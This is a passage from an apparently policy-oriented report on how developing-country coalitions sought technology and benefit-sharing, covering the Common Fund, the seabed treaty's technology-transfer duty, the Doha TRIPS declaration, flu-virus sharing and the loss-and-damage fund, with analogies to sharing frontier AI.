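| Projects and other measures | Up to $500 million in three years | At least $70 million, plus a voluntary target of $280 million |

The agreed buffer-stock money was one-fifteenth of the original $6 billion, though that comparison is slightly unfair because the original sum included borrowing. The agreed money was one-fifth of the $2 billion that governments were to contribute.

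Even this fund took a long time to start. Governments adopted the agreement in June 1980, but Amerasinghe's *The Common Fund for Commodities* explains that at least 90 states had to ratify it. The agreement entered into force in June 1989, and the fund began work in Amsterdam in 1991. By then most richer governments had lost faith in managing prices, and the buffer stock for tin had run out of money in 1985. The fund never made full use of its first account. It has mainly lent or granted money for projects that help small farmers and businesses produce and sell commodities. These projects may well be useful, but they do not stabilise world prices, which was the fund's original purpose.

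### Why the campaign fell short

Rothstein's explanation, that the Group demanded too much at once to be able to trade concessions, fits the votes of 1974 better than the negotiations that followed, when the Group seems to have been willing to settle for less than its full list. By 1985 the technology talks were stuck on one clause about subsidiaries. The corporations code paired duties for companies with protection for them. On the Common Fund, the Group accepted a fraction of what it had asked for.

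His argument about timing is stronger. In the late 1970s social democrats governed West Germany and Britain, Jimmy Carter was president of the United States, and trade unions in all three countries had their own reasons to want rules for multinational companies. Sten Niklasson, who chaired the corporations talks, thought 12 to 15 months of preparation would have been enough, but many delegations arrived with only "the faintest idea" of the practical issues. In 1980 UNCTAD completed a set of voluntary principles on restrictive business practices. If the Group had settled earlier for voluntary codes on technology and corporations, it might have reached some agreement on them too.

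The political scientist Stephen Krasner gave a different account in *Structural Conflict* (1985). He argued that developing countries wanted control as well as wealth, and that their governments preferred rules under which states, rather than markets, allocated resources. Richer states might give aid, but they would resist handing over that authority. The clauses that negotiators could not settle fit this theory closely. Delegates could agree on training and honest dealing, but not on whose law governed a contract, whose courts set compensation or whether a government could intervene in dealings between a parent company and its subsidiary. Group B also feared that even a weak body overseeing the corporations code would become a tribunal for its members' companies.

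Marin-Bosch's 1990 draft is harder for Krasner to explain, because it resolved the open questions along Western lines and the Americans and British still rejected it. He could answer that any UN code would have implied some UN authority over companies. A simpler explanation is that the companies' home governments no longer needed a deal. They had signed several hundred bilateral investment treaties, mostly with developing countries, which gave their companies much of the protection the governments had sought from the code. In the bargaining model, their outside option had improved so much that they had little left to gain from agreement.

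The oil exporters once used their position for the whole Group. When richer countries proposed a conference on energy in 1975, the exporters insisted that it also cover raw materials and development. Oil had brought the richer countries into negotiations, which the votes of 1974 had not done. The conference met in Paris, and by June 1977 its 27 participants had agreed that a common fund was needed, but not on its size or powers.

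The exporters did not make oil supplies conditional on the result, and in Nicholls's account they broke their promise of support. They had obvious reasons to hold back. They depended on oil sales, kept much of the income in Western banks and markets, and would have borne the whole cost of a boycott while sharing the benefits with more than a hundred other countries. Both codes were still unfinished in 1986, when the collapse of the oil price ended any remaining threat.

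The debt crisis best explains the timing of the codes' decline. Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its foreign creditors, and much of Latin America and Africa soon had similar trouble. Work on the corporations code had been going fairly well until then, but stopped making formal progress a year later. Governments that needed loans and investment were less willing to regulate investors, and by 1995 many had relaxed their technology-transfer laws. The crisis weakened the Group's will to keep asking for things that richer states had already refused, but it came after the worst cuts to the Common Fund and did not create the disagreement over the two tests for licence terms.

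Those states also resisted deliberately, and the American instructions of 1991 are the clearest evidence. They are better evidence of what Washington wanted than of what it achieved, because many of the governments its embassies approached already wanted foreign investment. At Nairobi in 1976, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had tried a subtler method. He proposed an International Resources Bank as an alternative to the Common Fund, to attract private capital to mines and other resource projects. Delegates rejected it by 33 votes to 31.

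Each government's resistance depended on what it stood to lose. According to the Common Fund's own history, the Netherlands was the fund's strongest supporter among developed countries, yet Raghavan's sources put it among the three hard-liners on the technology code. Contributing to the fund cost the Dutch a known and modest sum, while the code's rules on dealings within companies would have affected Philips, Shell and Unilever, which owned the technology.

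Both codes probably failed mainly because richer states refused to give up control over their companies' technology and investments. That refusal explains why negotiators deadlocked on particular clauses, whereas the debt crisis mainly explains why the Group gave up.

### What the campaign changed

Assessments of the NIEO are usually harsh. *The New International Economic Order, Interdependence, and Globalization* calls it a failure as a political programme and notes that the world economy moved in the opposite direction, towards freer markets. In *The NIEO as Usable Past*, the historian Nils Gilman is more sympathetic and sees value today in recovering the alternative future that the NIEO's supporters imagined.

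Its defenders can also point to practical gains. In 1975 the European Community signed the Lomé Convention with 46 African, Caribbean and Pacific states, which gave most of their exports free entry to its market and compensated them when their earnings from certain commodities fell. The International Fund for Agricultural Development, which OPEC members and richer countries financed together, followed in 1977. In 1979 the members of the world trade agreement, the GATT, gave lower tariffs for developing countries a permanent legal basis, replacing a temporary waiver.

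It is unclear how much the campaign contributed to these three agreements. Richer countries had begun granting tariff preferences in 1971, before the oil shock, and the European Community had older ties to many of the Lomé states. Still, all three agreements came while governments feared that other commodity producers would form cartels like OPEC, and Lomé's compensation scheme addressed the same problem as the Common Fund. The campaign probably made richer states more generous, but they could set the terms themselves, which the Group's codes would not have allowed.

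The unfinished codes had some influence too. Several developing countries drew on the technology draft when they wrote national laws, and some companies used it as a reference in contract negotiations. The OECD later added subjects from the corporations draft to its own guidelines for multinational companies. These ideas lasted, but each government could repeal its own laws, and the companies' home countries controlled the OECD guidelines.

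### Which causes could return

The oil shock, the debt crisis and the Cold War were specific to their time. The Soviet bloc supported the Group's resolutions but had little advanced technology to offer as an alternative. China has advanced AI models and a political interest in developing countries' support. The Group's members may therefore have an alternative if American companies refuse a request, which Soviet votes in 1974 did not give them.

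Private ownership of the technology is a lasting obstacle. Governments in the 1980s would promise free access only to technology they controlled, and the governments that host AI companies have the same reason for caution. Delay also favours whichever side can do without a deal. In the earlier negotiations, the companies' home governments could leave the codes unsettled for a decade while their firms carried on licensing and investing, but the Group needed a result before oil prices fell and its members ran short of money.

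Another lasting difficulty is that the Group's members compete with one another for investment. Sauvant points out that developing countries kept admitting foreign investors throughout the 1970s, although they could have imposed restrictions on their own. Each wanted strict common rules but could attract a factory by offering slightly better terms than its neighbour. By the 1990s most were competing in this way. Governments that now want data centres have the same incentive, and a common position agreed in New York does not stop one of them from offering a company cheaper power and fewer conditions.

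## Why did the seabed treaty's binding promise of technology fail?

Developing countries once won a binding promise of technology, in a treaty that another UN conference wrote while the talks on the technology code were stalling. The treaty required companies mining the deep seabed to sell their equipment and know-how to an international mining company and, in some cases, to developing countries. Only a few business consortia had this technology, so the treaty is the closest precedent for sharing something like frontier AI. The duty never applied, because governments agreed to drop it in July 1994, less than four months before the treaty came into force.

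### The common heritage of mankind

The minerals that first attracted interest are in potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, which lie on the ocean floor several kilometres down. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, warned that the few countries able to reach them might divide the seabed among themselves, and he asked the General Assembly to treat the seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". In 1969 the Assembly voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to call for a halt to exploitation until an international regime existed, but the United States and other countries with an interest in mining did not consider themselves bound. A year later the Assembly declared the common heritage principle by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

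The principle was easier to support because it left open who would mine and on what terms. American officials thought companies could take nodules as freely as fishing boats take fish. The Group of 77 thought the nodules already belonged to everyone, so a company needed permission from a body representing all the owners.

Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the Group's view for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction ("the Area"). Rights to the minerals are "vested in mankind as a whole", and nobody may acquire them except under the treaty's rules (International Seabed Authority, *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement*, 2025). The preamble also links the treaty to a "just and equitable international economic order", wording very similar to that of the Group's 1974 programme.

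### What the treaty required in 1982

Part XI created the International Seabed Authority to license and supervise mining. Every state that joins the treaty becomes a member of the Authority, with one vote in its Assembly. A 36-member Council makes most executive decisions. To mine, a company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the Authority.

The Group had wanted the Authority to do the mining itself, while the United States wanted it to do little more than register companies' claims. In 1976 Henry Kissinger proposed a compromise known as the parallel system. A company applying for a contract would survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one part to reserve for its own mining company, the Enterprise, or for developing countries, and the applicant would mine the other. The applicant could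 not know which part it would keep, so it had good reason to divide the area fairly. The Authority would also get a surveyed site without paying for the survey.

The Enterprise needed money and machinery to mine a site. The treaty therefore obliged member states to finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its other borrowing. Article 5 of Annex III dealt with the machinery and defined technology broadly, to include equipment, designs, manuals, training and the legal right to use them. La'o Hamutuk, a research institute in Timor-Leste, reproduces the article in full.

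Under Article 5, every contractor had to make its mining technology available to the Enterprise on "fair and reasonable commercial terms" whenever the Authority asked, provided the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market. Either side could take a dispute over the terms to binding arbitration. If the arbitrators found the contractor's offer unfair, the contractor had 45 days to improve it before the Authority could impose a fine or suspend or end the contract.

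The duty also covered technology the contractor did not own. If another firm's equipment was not generally for sale, a contractor could use it in the Area only with that firm's written assurance that the Enterprise could have it too. This requirement was far stronger than anything richer governments would accept in the technology code.

Developing countries had a weaker claim than the Enterprise. They could request a contractor's technology only to mine the site that the contractor had given up, and only if the Enterprise had not already requested it from that contractor. They could not pass the technology on to a third country. The entire duty to transfer technology was to end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production.

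The treaty also limited how much companies could mine, to protect countries that exported the same metals from mines on land. For up to 25 years, the ceiling on nickel from the international seabed would equal all the growth in world demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60 percent of the growth after that. If the world used 700,000 tonnes of nickel a year at the start of those five years and demand grew by 3 percent annually, the ceiling in the first year of mining would be about 126,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes of that for the Enterprise and allowed no mine to produce more than 46,500 tonnes, so all other companies together would have had room for fewer than two mines of the maximum size.

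Zaire and Zambia, which depended on copper and cobalt, wanted such limits, but so did Canada, a leading nickel exporter. Most of the Group's members imported these metals and would have gained from lower prices but, as with oil, they supported a demand that benefited a minority of them.

### The vote and the rival club

By 1980 President Jimmy Carter's negotiators had accepted most of this, including a compulsory sale of technology. Ronald Reagan's administration took office in January 1981 and ordered a review of the whole text. A year later Reagan announced that Part XI had to change. He objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale and the possibility that the Authority might share money with national liberation movements. He also wanted American influence over decisions to reflect the country's interests and financial contributions.

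His other main complaint concerned a review conference due 15 years after mining began. If the conference failed to agree within five years, three-quarters of the member states could adopt changes to the system, which would bind every member once three-quarters had ratified them. The United States could therefore have acquired new treaty obligations without its Senate's consent.

The conference made some concessions but kept the main structure. On 30 April 1982 it held a recorded vote at the request of the United States and adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey, the United States and Venezuela voted against, Turkey and Venezuela mainly because of maritime boundaries. The abstainers included Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, West Germany and most of the Soviet bloc. France and Japan voted in favour, although both had mining interests.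 The conference had offered early sites and protection for existing investments to "pioneer investors" from France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union, and to the Western consortia.

The countries with mining firms had meanwhile been preparing an alternative. The United States passed a law in 1980 that let it license its own companies to mine in international waters. West Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Japan passed similar laws over the next two years. In 1984 these five states, with Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands, agreed not to license sites that overlapped with one another's. The United States issued exploration licences to four consortia that same year.

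Eight governments could therefore offer companies most of what the Authority offered, without a compulsory sale or a production ceiling. But their licences could not bind anyone outside the eight. A bank lending a billion dollars to a Pacific mine would worry that most of the world's governments considered the mine illegal. This arrangement gave the mining states a better but imperfect outside option in the bargaining model.

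Metal prices fell in the 1980s and nobody opened a seabed mine, so neither side had to find out how good the alternative to the treaty was. The companies lost very little by waiting, and the developing countries had no revenue to lose.

### What the 1994 Agreement changed

In 1990 the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal consultations to bring the richer states into the Convention. It needed 60 ratifications to take effect, and Guyana supplied the sixtieth in November 1993. Almost all of the ratifying states were developing countries, and they would soon have had to pay for an Authority, and eventually an Enterprise, without most of the countries that had the money and technology.

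Governments settled on an Implementation Agreement, which overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The General Assembly adopted it on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

| Subject | 1982 treaty | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mining technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or through joint ventures |
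| The Enterprise's first mine | Members must lend or guarantee the money | Members owe nothing |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, but no subsidies beyond those that trade rules allow |
| Annual fee | $1 million from the start of a contract | An amount the Council sets, from the start of commercial production |
| Changing the system | Three-quarters of members could do it after the review conference | The Council must first agree by consensus |
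| Important Council decisions | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | Two-thirds with no chamber opposed, or consensus on certain subjects |

A small part of the technology duty survived. If the Enterprise or a developing country cannot buy the technology it needs, the Authority may ask contractors and their sponsoring governments to help. Governments promise to cooperate "fully and effectively" and to ensure that their companies do too. But any help must be consistent with "the effective protection of intellectual property rights", and the section sets no penalty for a company that refuses. Contractors must still train people from developing countries, which passes on some skills but not the equipment.

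The Enterprise remained mainly a plan. The Authority's secretariat performs the Enterprise's functions until it can operate independently, and it must begin mining through joint ventures. The company that gave up a reserved site has the first right to be the Enterprise's partner there. If the Enterprise does not apply to work on the site within 15 years of becoming independent or of the site being reserved, whichever is later, the company can apply for the site itself, provided it offers the Enterprise a share.

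The Agreement replaces production limits with a fund for developing countries whose mineral exports suffer because of seabed mining. The fund can use only voluntary contributions and any miners' payments left after the Authority covers its running costs. It therefore has no regular income until mining starts.

The voting rules changed the balance of power most. The Agreement divides the Council into chambers: four large consumers of the minerals, four of the largest investors in seabed mining, four major exporters, and the developing countries holding the other seats. An important decision fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three consumers or three investors can block the other 33 members. The Agreement also offers a seat to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States.

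The Assembly, where each member has an equal vote, lost much of its independence. It must either accept the Council's recommendation or send it back on all budgets and any matter within the Council's powers. Decisions involving money must also be based on recommendations from a new 15-member Finance Committee. The five largest contributors have guaranteed seats on the committee until the Authority can fund itself. Because the committee decides matters of substance by consensus, any one of these contributors can hold up a recommendation on how to share mining revenue.

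Germany, Italy, Japan, France and the United Kingdom joined within three years. The United States signed the Agreement, and President Bill Clinton sent it and the Convention to the Senate in October 1994, but the Senate has never voted on either.

### Seabed mining in 2026

The Authority now has 171 member states plus the European Union, according to *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) from RIFS, a sustainability institute in Potsdam. The Authority has not authorised any commercial mining, and it still lists the Enterprise as in development. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts by July 2026.

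Members have yet to agree on the mining code, the regulations under which a company could move from exploration to commercial mining. Part XI requires the Council to adopt these rules, and its recommendations on sharing the proceeds, by consensus. The 1994 Agreement lets a state that wants to sponsor a mine set the Council a two-year deadline. Nauru set one in 2021, but it passed in 2023 without a code. The Council met again in July 2026, and PINA's *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework… again* (2026), from a Pacific news association, lists the benefit-sharing rules among those that members have not finished or have barely begun to negotiate. RIFS expects the talks to continue into 2027.

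Some of the delay is deliberate. The Center for Biological Diversity says more than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, support a moratorium on seabed mining until scientists know more about the environmental damage. Nauru, by contrast, sponsors a subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, to explore one of the sites reserved for developing countries. The reserved sites have let small states earn fees as sponsors, but the parent company probably keeps most of the know-how.

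In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up mining licences under the 1980 American law, including for international waters. The Metals Company applied within days. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) later certified the company's exploration application, the first such certification under Trump. Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that NOAA had withheld documents from the public (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals, had cleared an earlier stage of the process in June (Schuler, *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move*, 2026).

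Mathlouthi (2026) writes in *The plume carries no flag* that the United States has already begun to license commercial recovery, but this seems premature. On 9 November, The Metals Company was still waiting for its exploration licence and commercial permit, and expected a decision by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Tomassoni (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* that the US government awarded leases later that month, but these are for US federal waters, where it does not need the Authority's permission.

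Mathlouthi separates the treaty's duties to prevent pollution from its bargain over who gets the minerals. The United States never joined the treaty, but he argues that customary international law still obliges it to prevent pollution and to assess the effects of mining beforehand. If he is right, staying out of a treaty frees a state from a duty to share more easily than from a duty not to cause harm.

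### Did the majority overreach?

The promise arguably failed because the Group demanded more than the states with the technology would accept. In the 1982 treaty, the Group used its numbers to get compulsory sales of technology, a funded Enterprise, production limits and a way to rewrite the rules later. The states with the technology refused to join, and twelve years later the Group gave up all four. It has received no mining revenue, and the United States is now preparing to license companies without the Authority. A more modest treaty might have brought the mining states in earlier and left developing countries with more votes in the Council.

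But the Group settled for a compromise with one American government instead of simply imposing its list. The parallel system was an American proposal, and Kissinger had also offered to help finance the Enterprise and supply it with technology. The next American government rejected the compromise. The 1994 Agreement met nearly all of Reagan's objections, but the Senate still did not approve it, so the United States stayed out.

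On the more favourable reading, the Group lost the terms it had negotiated but kept the institution. Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and other former critics accepted that no one can own the international seabed and that companies must apply to the Authority. The treaty still provides for reserved sites and for payments that members will share. Developing countries can also block important decisions through their own chamber of the Council. None of this existed in 1967, when whoever arrived first would probably have kept everything.

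The promise of technology failed because only the Enterprise and developing countries stood to gain from compulsory sales, and they had nothing to offer in exchange when the mining states demanded that the requirement be removed. Those states had a reason to keep the Authority, since their mining companies also needed a body that could grant secure rights to a site. The treaty's revenue-sharing will yield money only if mining begins under the Authority's rules. An American permit for the same kind of minerals makes that less likely, though buyers or lenders may still hesitate over minerals that 171 states could regard as unlawfully taken.

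### Where the comparison with AI breaks

The seabed lay outside every state, and in 1982 its minerals were still on the ocean floor, so the Group could claim a share without taking anything from an existing owner. AI chips, data centres and models already belong to companies and are located in states that can protect them. A UN declaration that frontier models are the common heritage of mankind would mean asking those states to give up something they already have.

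Seabed mining also had no market, so companies and governments could put off a decision for decades. AI companies are already selling their products, including to customers in developing countries. They have more to lose from a compulsory sale than the mining consortia did, but their customers' governments can bargain over the terms of business. Developing countries would also lose more by waiting than they did with seabed mining, because their competitors are already using the technology.

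AI developers also have more reason than mining companies to fear that a single transfer will end their control, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. A licence to build a mining system would have let the Enterprise become one more competitor, but only after years of work and a great deal of spending. A recipient of model weights would still need compute and skilled staff, just as the Enterprise needed a ship. And a model could be out of date long before a ten-year transfer duty expired.

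The 1982 duty was enforceable because a mining company had to accept it to get a site from the Authority and could lose the site for breaking it. The most important difference is that AI companies do not need a UN licence to train a model or sell access to it. Developing countries could attach a similar condition only to something they control, such as entry to their own markets, and each government would have to enforce it.

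## When have developing-country coalitions won real access?

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), whose partner laboratories passed such viruses on to vaccine makers. Four years later governments agreed that vaccine makers taking certain flu viruses from those laboratories would have to promise vaccines, drugs or licences in return. Developing countries already had viruses that companies needed, whereas the seabed treaty had tried to attach a similar condition to minerals nobody had yet mined.

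Two other campaigns had some success. In 2001 developing countries got the World Trade Organization (WTO) to confirm that governments may override patents on medicines. In 2022 the whole Group of 77 won a fund for countries damaged by climate change. The three campaigns differed greatly in how much help reached people afterwards.

### HIV drugs and the Doha Declaration

TRIPS, the 1994 agreement on intellectual property, requires WTO members to grant patents of at least 20 years in every field of technology. Many developing countries had not previously allowed patents on medicines. The agreement's most important exception is the compulsory licence, by which a government lets someone other than the patent's owner make a product and pay the owner a royalty.

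Governments that tried to use these exceptions faced legal challenges. *The Doha Ministerial Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health* (Syam, Munoz and colleagues, 2021) recounts that 39 drug companies sued South Africa over a law that relied on the exceptions, and that the United States brought a WTO case against Brazil's licensing rules. The AIDS epidemic made both cases notorious. The companies withdrew their suit after an international campaign, and in June 2001 African governments took the matter to the WTO.

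The developing countries mainly wanted other members to confirm rights they believed they already had. But their proposals also included permission to export medicines made under a compulsory licence, a right to use companies' confidential information in the public interest, and a promise that no government would threaten sanctions against another for protecting public health.

On 14 November 2001, ministers meeting in Doha, Qatar, adopted the WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*. It states that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health, and that each government may choose its own grounds for granting a compulsory licence and decide what counts as a national emergency. The United States had wanted it to cover only HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, but the final text adds "other epidemics". The declaration omits the demands about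 sanctions and confidential information, and ministers put off the question of exports.

Because the WTO decides by consensus, developing countries could hold up everything else, even though they could not outvote anyone. Richer governments badly wanted the Doha meeting to launch a new round of trade talks after their previous attempt collapsed in Seattle in 1999. Lewis, who covered Doha for the science news site SciDev.Net, reported that a failure to agree on medicines had threatened the outcome of the whole meeting. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, a law journal article, credits a coalition that held together throughout, which kept the European Union and the United States from outmanoeuvring it.

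The timing also helped. In October 2001, after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the American and Canadian governments considered overriding Bayer's patent on an antibiotic. This made it awkward for them to deny the same right to countries with millions of AIDS patients.

The Doha Declaration has more legal weight than most UN resolutions, because a WTO panel later treated it as an agreement on how to interpret TRIPS. It set out what governments could do, but it took nothing directly from the drug companies, and someone still had to make the drugs.

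Indian companies were already making generic HIV drugs. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so its manufacturers could legally copy foreign drugs. In 2000, a year of the standard three-drug HIV treatment cost more than $10,000 from the patent holders. In February 2001, nine months before Doha, the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350. Competition among generic producers brought the price below $100 by the late 2010s, and foreign donors paid for much of the treatment in the poorest countries.

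The Declaration therefore cannot have caused the first and largest fall in price. It probably made governments less afraid to buy the cheaper drugs, and it gave the least developed countries until 2016 before they had to enforce drug patents, a date the WTO later moved to 2033. In 2007, Brazil benefited from both the law and the generic producers. Merck offered Brazil the HIV drug efavirenz for $1.10 a pill, while Indian companies were selling it for about 45 cents, so Brazil issued a compulsory licence and imported the Indian version. Without the Indian companies, Brazil could not have used the licence until a local factory was ready.

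### The export licence and the Covid-19 waiver

Under TRIPS, a compulsory licence must mainly supply the domestic market, so countries without drug factories could not use one, and other countries could not freely export to them. The Doha ministers asked for an "expeditious solution" by the end of 2002. Developing countries wanted to amend the rule or reinterpret another article so that producers could export without the patent owner's consent. According to Syam and colleagues, the United States preferred a temporary waiver with many administrative conditions. It blocked a nearly finished text in December 2002 because the text covered too many diseases, then accepted it in August 2003 with an added statement on how members would use it.

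Under this mechanism, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. A manufacturer elsewhere then gets a compulsory licence for exactly that amount, and needs a new licence for each further order. The manufacturer makes the product look different from the original so that nobody can divert it to richer markets, and publishes the details of each shipment.

Only one order has ever gone through the WTO mechanism. In 2007 Rwanda told the WTO that it wanted 260,000 packs of a three-drug HIV tablet from Apotex, a Canadian manufacturer. The Canadian licence allowed 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year at two tablets a day. The first shipment left in September 2008, five years after the WTO agreed the mechanism. Apotex said it would not go through the process again unless Canada simplified it. Indian companies were already selling similar combinations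 at comparable prices, so Rwanda gained little by using the mechanism.

Bolivia tried to use the mechanism in 2021 to buy Covid-19 vaccines from another Canadian firm, Biolyse, which never obtained a licence. Syam and colleagues conclude that the mechanism has not lived up to its promise.

In October 2020, India and South Africa had made a much broader proposal, asking the WTO to suspend patents, copyright, industrial designs and the protection of trade secrets for all products needed against Covid-19 until most of the world was immune. About 100 governments supported them. The European Union, Switzerland and the United Kingdom opposed the proposal, as did the United States until May 2021, when it backed a waiver for vaccines only.

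Ministers agreed on a much smaller version of the waiver in June 2022. It covered patents on vaccines, and its main effect was that, for five years, developing countries could export more of what they made under compulsory licences. Members set a six-month deadline for deciding whether to include tests and treatments, but gave up in early 2024 without agreeing. By June 2022 the world had more vaccine than health services were using, so even a generous waiver would have come too late for most people.

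The original proposal might not have produced many vaccines either. Suspending trade-secret protection lets a company use know-how it has obtained, but does not require the owner to share any. In early 2022 Afrigen, a South African company in a WHO programme, made laboratory quantities of a vaccine modelled on Moderna's from published information. Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, but did not help Afrigen. Afrigen had enough permission to start but lacked experience of manufacturing the vaccine on a large scale. An unpublished AI model would present the same difficulty.

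Some supply did come from developing countries. Chinese companies sent well over a billion doses abroad, and the Serum Institute of India made AstraZeneca's vaccine under licence for COVAX, the international scheme to supply poorer countries. But India halted exports in spring 2021, when infections surged at home, which left COVAX short for months. Indian producers gave the other members of the Group of 77 an alternative to Western companies only while the Indian government allowed exports.

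### Flu viruses in exchange for vaccines

By early 2007 Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 than any other country. Like other countries, it had been sending its viruses to WHO's laboratory network without payment. Then its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesians would probably have to buy that vaccine at a commercial price, if they could get it at all.

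Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, demanded benefit-sharing, meaning that the suppliers of a resource get a share in what others make from it. Her government relied on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty under which states control access to the genetic resources on their territory. Flu viruses mutate, so vaccine makers need recent samples, and withholding them threatened the preparations of every country that feared a pandemic.

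Withholding the samples was dangerous because a missed mutation could have killed Indonesians first, and critics in richer countries accused Supari of putting the whole world at risk. Indonesia was also not the only source of samples, since the same virus was infecting people in Vietnam, Egypt and China. Many developing countries supported its demand for new rules, but few stopped sending their own samples.

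Indonesia's refusal led to negotiations within months, but they took until 2011. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, Mexico shared its viruses quickly, but richer countries had already reserved much of the world's vaccine production. This strengthened Indonesia's argument, so it is difficult to say how much the refusal would have achieved on its own.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. The Framework is not a treaty, but it works through contracts, which bind the companies that sign them. Countries send flu viruses with pandemic potential to WHO's network. A manufacturer of vaccines or antiviral drugs that wants them must accept at least two of six commitments:

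- donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO as it produces it
- reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed amount of antiviral drugs
- reserve an agreed amount of antiviral drugs at affordable prices
- license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, with affordable royalties
- license it to them, or to WHO, without royalties

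A company that took the first two options and made 200 million doses in a pandemic would give away 20 million and sell another 20 million cheaply. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year, half of what the network cost to run in 2010. In the Framework's first ten years, WHO collected more than $200 million and signed contracts with more than a dozen large manufacturers. It spends most of the money on laboratories, disease surveillance and other preparations in developing countries.

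Unlike the seabed treaty, the flu contracts let each company choose the commitments it finds least burdensome, and most have chosen to promise doses. This flexibility probably explains both why the companies signed and why the Framework has done much more to fund laboratories and surveillance than to spread the ability to make vaccines.

The money is also small beside a flu vaccine market worth several billion dollars a year. The promise of doses is untested, because no flu pandemic has occurred since the Framework began. A government facing one might stop a company on its territory from exporting doses, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines in 2021.

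The contracts have also become weaker as technology has advanced, because they apply to physical samples, and a laboratory can now publish a virus's genetic sequence online for anyone to use to reconstruct the relevant parts. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine without a sample, within days of Chinese scientists publishing the sequence in January 2020. A country that wants payment for its viruses therefore has to control the genetic information too. Proposals to charge for AI training data also face the problem of controlling information.

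### The Pandemic Agreement

Developing countries are now trying to extend this exchange to other diseases. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. But states cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

The main text already sets out the broad terms. In a pandemic, companies that join the system would make about 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO as they produced them, at least half of that as donations. The Agreement also covers technology transfer, but only on terms that the technology's owner willingly accepts.

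The annex has to turn this into contracts, and negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as the Assembly of May 2027. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits after two weeks of talks ended on 13 November.

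Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which laboratories and sequence databases will take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. They had not settled which pathogens the annex would cover, or whether to leave out flu because it has its own framework. The databases matter most for leverage, because companies have much less reason to sign a contract if they can download a sequence without accepting any conditions.

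Some delegations told Ramakrishnan's organisation, Third World Network, that they saw no reason to hurry when the stakes were so high. But waiting is risky for them, because the United States, which left WHO in January 2026, has asked African governments for pathogen samples as part of bilateral health-aid agreements. A government that urgently needs the aid may well accept. Each such agreement gives American companies another way to obtain samples that the annex would offer them only in return for vaccines.

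### The loss-and-damage fund

In climate negotiations, "loss and damage" means harm that countries have failed to prevent by cutting emissions or adapting. Small island states first asked for compensation in the early 1990s. Richer governments resisted for three decades, partly because they feared legal liability, and in 2021 they refused the Group of 77's request for a special financing facility.

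They gave way a year later at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt. Pakistan chaired the Group that year and had just suffered floods that affected 33 million people. LSE (2022) credits the Group's united front with getting money for loss and damage onto the agenda, and Khetran (2022), in *Pakistan at COP27*, notes that no earlier climate summit had formally included the subject.

Chatham House's *The historic loss and damage fund* (2023) draws on conversations with negotiators from both sides, who agreed that the Group's unity was critical. Developing countries said from the start that the fund was a "make-or-break" issue, and campaigners and the press made it the test of the summit. Climate summits, like the WTO, work by consensus, so the Group could hold up decisions on cutting emissions that richer countries wanted.

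Well into the second week, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States were still offering only a process to study the question. Late on what should have been the second-to-last day, the EU announced that it could accept a fund on condition of progress on emissions, a focus on the most vulnerable countries and a wider range of donors. The announcement surprised most delegates, and the EU could not withdraw it later, even though it did not get everything it had asked for.

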